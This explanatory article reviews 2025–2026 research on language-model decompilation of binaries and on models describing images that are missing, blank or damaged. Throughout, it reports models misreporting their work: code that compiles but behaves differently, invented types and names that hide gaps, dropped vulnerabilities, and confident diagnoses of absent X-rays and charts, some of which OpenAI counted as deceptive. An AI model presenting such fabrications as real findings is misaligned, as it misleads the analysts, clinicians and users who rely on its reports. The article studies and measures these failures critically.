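A model can sometimes name a malware family from a few strings, but it has to follow the machine instructions to recover a program's source code. Conventional decompilers do this with fixed rules. Language models either rewrite a decompiler's pseudo-C or work directly from the assembly. Their output is usually readable C, even when it doesn't behave like the original program. Parts of it can't have come from the binary, because the compiler discarded that information.

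### What compilation destroys

These two C functions have different names and purposes:

```
int total_price(int unit_price, int quantity) { return unit_price * quantity; }
int area(int width, int height) { return width * height; }
```

A compiler for 64-bit Linux can turn either of them into the same six bytes, `89 F8 0F AF C6 C3`, which copy the first number, multiply it by the second and return the result. As Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *CoDe-R*, compilers often turn different sources into identical assembly, so the assembly alone doesn't show which source it came from.

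A model can tell from these bytes that the function multiplies two 32-bit integers. That part of its answer is grounded, because the bytes for an addition would have led it to a different answer. But the bytes don't show that the integers were a price and a quantity. If the model calls the function `total_price`, it has guessed, even if the name is right, because a function called `area` would have compiled to the same bytes and been given the same name. The model also can't tell whether the integers were signed, because signed and unsigned multiplication give the same lower 32 bits.

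*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among what compilation discards. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds variable names and custom data structures. It also notes that optimizing compilers restructure the logic, for example by merging a function into its caller or deleting code that has no effect.

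| Part of the source | What usually survives | What a model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, constants and calls | Instructions with the same effect | Little, except how the programmer wrote them |
| Types | Sizes, and sometimes signedness | The type's name and purpose |
| Loops and branches | Jumps and their conditions | Whether the programmer wrote `for` or `while` |
| Data structures | Distances between fields in memory | Field names, and fields the code never uses |
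| Variable names and comments | Nothing, unless debugging information remains | Everything |

Other evidence in the program can support a name. If the result goes straight into a message that begins "Total:", `total_price` is a reasonable inference. A name like `product` needs no such evidence because it only describes what the instructions do. Names that refer to things outside the program, such as prices or passwords, need more caution.

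Conventional decompilers make many of these gaps visible. For example, Ghidra may give a variable the type `undefined4`, which means it takes up four bytes and its type is unknown. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, found that language models tend to replace such placeholders with invented fields, types and function calls. This makes the code easier to read but hides where the gaps were.

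### Code that compiles, can be called and works

Since no method can recover the original text with certainty, the practical goal is readable code that behaves like the original program. In October 2026, Kohli and colleagues reviewed 18 methods that use language models for this task, along with four evaluations of such methods. They counted 53 different measures of success across these papers. Three of the measures they discuss are nested:

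- The recompilation rate (RC) is the share of recovered functions that compile on their own.
- The recompilation rate with caller interface (RCI) also requires the function to compile together with code that calls it, so its parameters and return type have to fit.
- The re-execution rate (RE) also requires the right outputs on a set of test inputs.

Every function that meets a stricter requirement also meets the looser ones, so RE ≤ RCI ≤ RC.

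Suppose the original function takes an array and its length and returns the sum of the elements. A recovered version that takes only the array may compile, but existing callers pass it two arguments, so it counts only toward RC. A version that takes both arguments but skips the last element counts toward RCI. It fails RE only if a test includes an array whose last element isn't zero.

### The form of the input changes the result

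To compare input forms, Kohli and colleagues compiled 50 C functions for 64-bit Intel processors and removed the symbols, which include function names. They gave each function as hex, assembly, P-code or pseudo-C to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. P-code is the intermediate language Ghidra uses between machine code and pseudo-C. The model had one attempt and no feedback. The table shows how many of the 50 functions had the right interface and how many also behaved correctly.

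| Input | Right interface, unoptimized | Correct behavior, unoptimized | Right interface, optimized | Correct behavior, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 16 (32%) | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) |
| Assembly | 30 (60%) | 17 (34%) | 17 (34%) | 8 (16%) |
| P-code | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) |
| Pseudo-C | 29 (58%) | 25 (50%) | 27 (54%) | 22 (44%) |

Sixteen functions generated from unoptimized hex compiled with the right interface, but 13 of them did the wrong thing. A user who checked only that the code compiled and fitted into the surrounding program would have accepted all 16. Only 4 of the 29 such functions generated from pseudo-C were wrong.

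Checking only whether the code compiled would also have hidden the advantage of pseudo-C over assembly. Pseudo-C and assembly yielded almost the same number of functions with the right interface, but 13 of the 30 from assembly were wrong.

Hex and assembly contain essentially the same instructions, so the drop from 17 correct functions to 3 comes mostly from the model's difficulty in decoding hex. P-code did little better than hex, even though Ghidra had already decoded the instructions. This is likely because models see far less P-code than assembly in training, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

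Optimization lowered the number of functions recovered correctly from both assembly and pseudo-C. From optimized hex, Gemma produced only five functions with the right interface, so fewer of its errors looked usable. Qwen3.8-27B, however, produced 16 functions with the right interface from the same hex, and 14 of them were wrong.

With only 50 functions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The gap between hex and pseudo-C is far larger, but smaller differences could be due to chance. In a nearly identical test elsewhere in the study, the same model correctly recovered 15 functions instead of 17 from unoptimized assembly.

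The functions came from ExeBench, a public benchmark that predates the training data of every model in the study, so the models may have memorized some of the sources. Kohli and colleagues reply that they are mainly comparing methods. This partly answers the concern, but a model may recognize a memorized function more easily in pseudo-C than in hex, which would affect the comparison too. Kohli and colleagues also used one fixed prompt per task, and other wording would probably change the scores.

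In a larger test, Kohli and colleagues also found better results with pseudo-C than with assembly. They ran eight published methods on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 functions for nine processor types at five optimization levels, with and without symbols. Re-execution rates were 25 to 58% for the five methods that start from pseudo-C and 3 to 7% for the three that start from assembly.

Much of that gap comes from the change of processor. LLM4Decompile, a family of specialized models, has one version that takes assembly and another that takes Ghidra's pseudo-C. On 64-bit Intel code, the type they were trained on, the assembly version scored 22% and the pseudo-C version 32%. On 32-bit Intel code, the assembly version scored 0% and the pseudo-C version 33%. Ghidra's pseudo-C looks similar whatever the processor, so the model doesn't need to handle each instruction set.

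Removing the symbols barely changed the behavior scores of the best methods. Agent4Decompile, the highest scorer, fell from 59% to 58%. This fits the idea that a model can recover the logic without knowing the names.

Results were much worse for programs in languages other than C. The researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 translate the 50 functions into C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, and compiled the translations. When Gemma tried to recover the C++ source in one attempt, 94% of its answers compiled but only 11% behaved correctly, compared with 47% for C. Most of the failed C++ and Rust answers had signatures that the test program couldn't call. Asking for C instead of the original language helped. With one round of compiler feedback, 27% of the C++ programs worked when the model recovered them as C, compared with 12% as C++.

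### What a compiler's messages add

A compiler reports undeclared variables, conflicting types and wrong numbers of arguments, and a model can use these messages to revise its code. Kohli and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B one round of this feedback on the pseudo-C task.

| Functions, of 50 | Right interface | Correct behavior | Right interface but wrong behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized, one attempt | 29 | 25 | 4 |
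| Unoptimized, with compiler feedback | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| Optimized, one attempt | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Optimized, with compiler feedback | 36 | 28 | 8 |

Compiler feedback produced six more correct functions at each level, so some of the code that had failed to compile had sound logic. It also produced three more functions that fitted into the program but did the wrong thing. When the model reviewed its code without a compiler, it produced only two more correct functions at each level.

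These gains depend on knowing how the rest of the program calls the function. Someone with only a stripped binary may have to guess the interface, and the compiler can't correct that guess without a caller to compare it with. Kohli and colleagues expect much less improvement in that case.

*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) includes a test of whether models can repair decompiler output so that it recompiles. Qwen3.5-Plus succeeded in 62.8% of cases and MiniMax-M2.5 in 35.8%. Syntax errors were common, but the models struggled more with type errors and unresolved symbols, which are fixed using information that compilation tends to remove.

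### Compile, run and correct

Running the recovered code can expose errors that a compiler can't detect. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise their code after seeing compiler messages, crashes and failed tests.

In one example, the original function fills an array, starting with the array's size and adding two for each later element, so an input of 3 should give 3, 5, 7. The model's first version calculated the later elements as `(i + 1) * 2 + size`, which gives 3, 7, 9. The code compiled and looked reasonable. Given the failed test, the model changed the expression to `i * 2 + a1`, where `a1` is the size, which produced the right values.

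During training, the model received a reward for each attempt. The published weights imply that similarity to the original source could raise the reward by up to 0.5 for any attempt that was a C function.

| Outcome of an attempt | Reward before similarity |
|---|---|
| Not a C function, for example an explanation | −1.5 |
| Doesn't compile | −0.5 |
| Compiles but crashes or runs too long | −0.1 |
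| Runs but gives wrong outputs | 0.2 |
| Passes all tests | 1.5 |

These rewards teach the model to prefer working code, but they also score abstention below any wrong function. A reply that the bytes were unreadable would earn −1.5, while a function with wrong outputs earns at least 0.2. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive to guess in ordinary benchmarks, but it is stronger here.

The training worked well on familiar material, but scores fell with a different compiler or decompiler. With up to three attempts per function, the version with 6.7 billion parameters reached a re-execution rate of 94.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, when it worked from the pseudo-C of the commercial decompiler IDA Pro. The rate was 65.3% when the researchers compiled the same problems with a compiler that wasn't used in training, and 50.6% when they replaced IDA Pro with Ghidra.

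*Recompilation Is Not Enough* (Huang, Liu and Chi, 2026) applied the same idea to whole programs. A language model repaired the decompiled C of 104 tools from GNU Coreutils, the standard command-line programs on Linux, using two loops. In the first, it used compiler and linker errors to fix the code until the program built. In the second, it used differences in output, error messages and exit codes from basic checks and the tool's official tests.

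Of the 104 programs, 91 built and passed the tests, 9 never built, and 4 built but failed the tests. The rebuilt version of `cut`, which extracts columns from text, passed the basic checks, so it would have looked finished without the official tests. It passed only two of those five tests, and two more rounds of repair fixed the failures.

The 91 successes don't establish that the rebuilt programs are equivalent to the originals. Huang and colleagues used the official tests both to guide the repairs and to evaluate them, so the model could fix just the cases the tests covered. They did check the repairs for hard-coded answers and copied source code. Coreutils is also open source, so a model may remember parts of it even though the researchers withheld the source. They present the results as preliminary because the programs all come from one family of tools with predictable text output.

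### Errors that the tests don't reach

Passing a fixed set of tests shows only that the recovered code works on those inputs. Liu, Raff and Micinski looked for errors that such tests miss. They generated many inputs by fuzzing, which repeatedly changes inputs to reach new parts of a program, and compared the results of the original and recovered functions. Of the recovered functions that passed every test supplied with their benchmark, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one generated input. For one system, the figure was 13%.

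One of these functions, `decode6`, converts a position into coordinates by dividing an area into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. In an area 16 wide and 8 high, position 100 falls in the last band, after two full ones. That band starts at column 2 × 6 = 12, and the correct coordinates are (12, 6).

The model SK2Decompile used one variable for both the normal band width of six and the width of the last band, which is four here. Once that variable became four, the code also counted the earlier bands as four columns wide and returned (8, −2). The code passed all ten supplied tests because none reached the last band, but it failed on 30 of 100 generated inputs. The output of Ghidra and IDA Pro's Hex-Rays decompiler was harder to read but correct on all 100.

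Rewriting can therefore make code more likely to compile but less faithful to the original. On functions from real GitHub projects, the strongest model for refining Ghidra's output raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original behavior fell from 74% to 62%. If both measures are shares of all the functions, the share that compiled but behaved differently rose from about 1% to 28%.

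The same study included functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. In up to a tenth of cases, some systems produced code that no longer crashed where the original did. A model may add a missing safety check because most code of that kind has one. This repair would help a programmer but mislead an analyst looking for the flaw.

Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, search for such differences with symbolic execution. This technique treats a program's inputs as unknowns and records the conditions under which the program follows each path. A solver then looks for an input x that satisfies

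φ(x) ∧ ψ(x) ∧ f(x) ≠ g(x),

where φ and ψ are the conditions for one path through the original and one through the recovered program, and f(x) and g(x) are their outputs. If the solver finds such an input, the system runs both programs on it to confirm the difference.

In one example, the original function rejects any request that extends past the end of a buffer. The recovered version adds the request's offset and length and compares the sum with the buffer's size. It agrees with the original on every supplied test. But a 32-bit sum can wrap around, so an offset of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 1 add up to 0, and the recovered function accepts a request far outside the buffer.

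Among recovered functions that passed all ten supplied tests, this method found confirmed differences in 4.5%, compared with 2.4% for fuzzing. Giving the model these counterexamples also helped it repair functions that had failed the tests. After one revision, 93.3% passed, compared with 90.1% when the model saw only the ordinary test results. Finding no difference is stronger evidence of equivalence than passing ten tests, but the search covers only the paths, memory and external functions that the system could model.

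### Detecting distortions in decompiler output

The pseudo-C that models start from has flaws of its own. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FidelityGPT*, built a system that uses GPT-4o to label six kinds of distortion in pseudo-C and then correct them:

- awkward access to arrays and data structures through pointers
- text that appears as numbers or references
- unnatural loops and branches
- redundant variables and assignments
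- unexpected return values
- symbols or functions that belong to the compiler or decompiler

Before labeling the code, the system looks up similar lines in a small database of known distortions. On 620 functions, its labels had an accuracy of 89% and a precision of 83%, so about one in six lines it flagged was not distorted. Giving GPT-4o only the definitions of the six kinds of distortion produced almost the same accuracy, 87%, but a precision of 73%. Accuracy is less informative than precision here because most lines may be undistorted, and accuracy counts each of those that the system correctly leaves unflagged.

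FidelityGPT marks each line that it has corrected. The researchers checked the marked lines by hand and judged 94% of them to be improvements of some kind. When they excluded new variable names and simple type changes, which don't affect what the code does, the figure fell to 64%. DeGPT, an earlier system, scored 83% and 37% on the same measures. So about 30% of FidelityGPT's marked lines improved only names or types, which are often guesses. The scores also leave out distortions that FidelityGPT missed. In a separate test, recall for redundant variables was 31% in functions of about 30 lines and zero in those of 80 lines or more, so the full system splits functions longer than 50 lines into blocks.

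Some of the distortions in FidelityGPT's scheme are differences in style that can't be identified from the machine code alone. For example, the scheme counts it as a distortion if the source has a `while` loop and the decompiler prints a `for` loop. Without the source, a model can judge only which version looks more natural.

Kohli and colleagues later tested FidelityGPT with Gemma 4 31B in a comparison of eight methods. FidelityGPT improved readability the most, but only 35% of its functions behaved correctly. Agent4Decompile, which uses feedback from compiling and running the code, reached 58% but barely improved readability.

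### Results from newer models

In the AutoDecompiler study, published in June 2026 and later revised, Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested larger general models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The table gives the models' average re-execution rates across four optimization levels. A coding agent can use tools and revise its work.

| Model | Input | HumanEval | MBPP |
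|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Assembly | 60.1% | 55.8% |
| Codex, a coding agent with GPT-5.6 | Assembly | 66.3% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Pseudo-C | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek Harness, a coding agent with DeepSeek-V4 | Pseudo-C | 93.8% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.6 still produced many functions that compiled but did the wrong thing. Averaged over both sets, 85% of its answers compiled and 58% behaved correctly. On HumanEval, it got 78% right without optimization and 52 to 55% with it. The coding agents helped a lot in one case, but in the others they made little difference or did some harm. Both sets are public, so the models may have seen the original problems in training.

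Hobbyists who reconstruct old video games use a stricter test called matching decompilation, in which the recovered C must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. This requires the right compiler and settings but no test inputs. An error that changes the instructions causes a visible mismatch.

gambiconf's *Fable 5*, a post in a newsletter on this work, compared Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55 functions. Fable 5 did better on the hard ones at four times the cost. In gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, the coding agent Claude Code matched 51% of a Game Boy Advance game from 2001.

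The test also makes it practical to let a model abstain. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis ran Claude Opus 4.5 on functions from a Nintendo 64 game and told it to give up if more than ten attempts brought no progress. The unfinished functions stay on a to-do list instead of entering the project as plausible C.

Even an exact match leaves the names unconfirmed. Renaming `total_price` to `area` produces the same six bytes, so both versions would pass.

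## Describing images that are missing or unreadable

Unlike recovered code, a description of an image can't be checked by compiling and running it. If the model never received the image, every detail in the description comes from the model's prior. Asadi and colleagues, the Stanford group that called this behavior a mirage, published a study in March 2026 that measured how often it happens.

### Two hundred questions with no picture

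Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about 20 kinds of image, including medical scans, handwritten notes, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. The models were mostly versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude from late 2025. GPT-5 judged each reply, and any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

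The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with textbook features. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 said Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro said Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the Moon.

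The 60% figure depends on how the judge sorted the replies. The judge didn't count a reply as a mirage if the model described a nonexistent picture but added that it wasn't sure, so the rate may be too low. But it did count replies that gave only general information without claiming to see anything.

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction, common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence, although there was none. Mirage rates rose to between 90 and 100% for most models.

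A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate greatly. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat products than through the developer interfaces, but the attachment line removed most of that advantage. Software built on a model therefore creates the conditions in which a mirage is most likely if it writes "1 attachment" into the prompt because an upload succeeded and then loses the image.

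To see what models invent in medicine, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image: a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times without attaching an image. The diagnoses leaned toward disease, including conditions that would need urgent follow-up. But the test covered only one model, and the prompt claimed an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which suggests that there is something to diagnose.

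Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, without providing the image, it wrote a structured report that described the X-ray as normal. A doctor may not check the scan after reading an invented normal result, as they probably would after reading about an invented stroke.

### How much of a benchmark score needs the image

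Asadi and colleagues also ran six benchmarks of image and video understanding with and without the visual material. They defined a mirage score as

accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

The scores averaged roughly 70 to 80%, but the formula doesn't correct for chance, so they may overstate how much of the models' apparent visual ability comes from something other than vision. For example, the VQA-RAD benchmark has 430 yes/no questions about medical images. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a model with 70% accuracy when it sees the images would have a mirage score of 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, even if it learned nothing from the text.

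A fairer measure subtracts the chance score c from both accuracies:

(accuracy without images − c) ÷ (accuracy with images − c).

The study includes enough data to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Asadi and colleagues describe the first two as having five answer options and MMMU-Pro as having four, so c is 20% for the first two and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

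| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
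| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still kept about half of their advantage over guessing after the correction. Gemini 3 Pro kept only a quarter to a third, although it was the most accurate of the three with images.

The table also contradicts one of the study's broader claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. But on MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and images added 39.9 points. The claim could still be true of the main experiment if the table's counts came from a separate run.

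Even the corrected share doesn't measure what a model does when it has the image. A model may be able to answer a question from the patient's age, symptoms and history alone, but still examine the scan when it has one. The prompts for several benchmarks also required the model to choose exactly one option, so picking C isn't necessarily a claim to have seen anything. The mirage score therefore mainly measures how predictable the questions are, while the 200 open questions are a better test of whether models report that an image is missing.

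The study's best evidence about benchmarks comes from a text-only model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and the radiologists. Qwen released the base model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers beforehand.

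The leading models and the radiologists didn't necessarily use the same patterns as the small model, which had the advantage of studying 100,000 similar questions. But a model with no access to the X-rays reached the top score, so a top score on that test isn't evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

### Telling the model to guess

Developers of image benchmarks often look for questions that can be answered without the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. For the guessing method, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

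Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the two prompts were equally good and the subjects were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

The researchers suggest that when the model assumes an image exists, it draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. That is possible, but besides telling the model that the image was missing, the guessing prompt asked it to answer from knowledge and give a written reason. Either request could also change how the model approaches the question. Separating these explanations would require a prompt that mentions the missing image but is otherwise identical.

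Whatever the cause, a benchmark developer who only asks models to guess will fail to identify some of the questions that the models can answer without the image.

### A cleaned benchmark that selects against the models' guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing benchmarks with a method called B-Clean, which runs each model without images, then removes every question that any model answered correctly. With the three models above, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

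These percentages overstate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. If three models guess independently and at random on questions with five options, the chance that all three miss a question is 0.8³, or 51%. The method would therefore remove 49% of the benchmark even if its text contained no clues. With four options, it would remove 58%.

The accuracies of the models on the remaining questions, this time with images, are also hard to interpret.

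| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean's selection of questions can explain a score below chance, which a weak ability to read images can't. For example, a model might be unable to read any of the images in a set of 100 five-option questions and always give the same answer to a given question. If it gets 20 right by luck, it will get the same 20 right without the images. B-Clean removes those 20 and leaves the 80 the model got wrong, so the model's accuracy falls from 20% to zero with no change in its ability to read images.

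MicroVQA is especially prone to this effect because 650 of its 1,042 questions ask for a hypothesis or an experiment rather than a direct reading of the image. A model that picks the wrong hypothesis from the text alone may well keep it after seeing the image.

The same selection also gives evidence that models use images. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, each model had answered every remaining question incorrectly without the image. With the image, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of them right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 72.8%. Some answers would change between runs, but random variation could hardly explain why about two thirds or more became correct.

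Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are relative, not absolute. They also point out that cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, only second and third place switched, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The new gaps between second and third place are about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be due to chance.

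Models from late 2025 often described absent images, and a benchmark score can be high without visual evidence. Neither finding depends on these calculations. The numbers don't support the stronger claim that 70 to 80% of the models' visual performance was an illusion, and the cleaned scores shouldn't be used as estimates of how well a model sees.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

OpenAI had tested for this failure seven months earlier. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes an experiment with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the charts and measured how many responses a classifier labeled deceptive. Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 has a similar test, which measured whether the model attempted an answer and separated prompts with strict output rules from more lenient ones.

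| Model | Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025, lenient output rules | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025, strict output rules | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025, lenient output rules | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025, strict output rules | 88.8% |

Training probably explains much of the difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks with important content removed, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This fits the evidence that models learn to decline when their training includes examples of declining. But the test closely resembled the training, so the 9% may not apply to other kinds of request. In the Stanford study, GPT-5 still produced the kidney slide and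 the normal chest X-ray.

The improvement also didn't last. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's high rate of invented answers partly to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this literally can't report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. But GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate under strict and lenient rules, so a strict format doesn't always cause more invented answers. GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient rules, which the format instructions don't explain.

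A model's overall honesty can be a poor guide to how it handles a missing image. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses and 7.7% of GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5.2 invented more answers about missing charts than GPT-5.1 did.

OpenAI's later system cards rely more on real traffic. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI took conversations representative of ChatGPT use, had the new model write the final reply, and labeled the results for several kinds of deception. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used the same approach and found more fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4, although OpenAI thinks that removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false positives.

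Traffic tests help estimate how often users encounter a problem, but they can obscure rare ones. If one request in a thousand has a missing image and the model invents an answer every time, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Newer models may ask for missing information less often. On HealthBench, a set of simulated health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and listed this as a weakness when information may be missing.

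Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a broader test of input hallucinations. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, one set of 500 prompts refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. Another 500 involve tasks that require tools the model doesn't have. Missing images are only part of the first set, so its results aren't directly comparable with the CharXiv rates.

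### Why one model can have several rates

These tests differ in what they count as a failure. Under the Stanford rule, a model could describe an imaginary chart, add that it was unsure, and pass. In OpenAI's December test, the same reply would probably fail because the model attempted an answer.

They also differ in the answers they allow. A model can answer an open question with "I don't see an image", but a multiple-choice question or an integer-only format may not allow that. The surrounding text matters too, as the effect of the attachment line shows. The subject also affects how easily a model can invent an answer. A chart question may need a specific number from a specific line, whereas almost any textbook description will fit an unspecified tissue slide.

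A single mirage rate for a model is therefore not very informative. Someone planning to use a model on chest X-rays with a fixed reporting template should look for a rate measured with that template, the same interface, and the current version of the model.

### Blank pictures, damaged files and silence

A blank image is harder to detect from the request log than a missing one because the model still receives an image with a normal-looking token count.

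Blank images can also mislead models more often than wrong ones, as they did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before retraining. One possible reason is that a blank image contains nothing that contradicts the question, whereas a picture of a street, for example, conflicts with a question about a fracture.

The model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline blank images still accepted most wrong ones, so passing a blank-image test is weak evidence that a model can handle other faults. A damaged scan may be more similar to a wrong image than to a blank one, since it still has shapes and textures that look like content.

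Files can also be damaged without causing an error, as most of the JPEGs that Pérez and colleagues altered were. Depending on where the change is, the picture may look normal, or large parts of it may be shifted or discolored. Blur and noise remove information more gradually. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring makes models rely less on the image, which suggests that the prior supplies more of the answer and the description becomes more typical for that kind of image.

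Conventional software can catch the simplest case before the model sees it:

```
from PIL import Image
print(Image.open("scan.png").convert("L").getextrema())
```

This program converts the picture to shades of gray and prints the darkest and brightest values. A solid black picture gives `(0, 0)`, and any picture in a single color gives two equal numbers. It won't catch noise, which usually contains both dark and bright pixels, so a person still has to look at the picture.

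Speech recognizers can make a similar error when the audio contains no speech. A modern recognizer predicts text from sound but also learns which words usually follow one another, and it can produce text from those word patterns alone. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper made in 2023 and reported in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or made false associations.

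The recordings included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Invented text was more common when a larger share of the recording contained no voice. These recordings also contained speech, so the correlation doesn't give a rate for complete silence, and newer recognizers may behave differently. But we would expect this pattern if the prior supplies words where the audio has none. Many transcription systems reduce the risk by running a separate speech detector first and sending the recognizer only the parts with a voice.

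### When the image does arrive

A model can also misread a picture that is present and clear. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Humanity's First Exam*, giving 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions that are easy for people. The models worked without tools. Of the questions, 316 include an image, and one of these is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

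The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got everything right in a family of four closely related questions, with four attempts at each. The table shows this stricter score for some of the models.

| Model | All questions | Vision questions | Math and algorithmic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
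| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41.6% | 26.1% | 70.3% |

The strict score requires 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were spread randomly, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The actual figure is 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts. Asking a model the same question again will therefore expose some misreadings, but the model will repeat many others.

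Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring difficulty.

The 73% is high partly because images appear in 58% of the questions, so they would account for more than half of the errors even if every question were equally hard. The figure also mostly reflects the weaker models, because they made most of the mistakes. The published accuracies imply that the five best models produced only about 9% of the failed attempts. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned the causes after reading one failed response for each model and question, and no human annotators validated its labels. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling, it chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of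 the errors to perception.

The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. They included a family's original question only if people solved it in at least three of four attempts, and people's accuracy on these questions was 90.8%. The test is useful for finding where models fail, but its error rates don't apply to everyday pictures.

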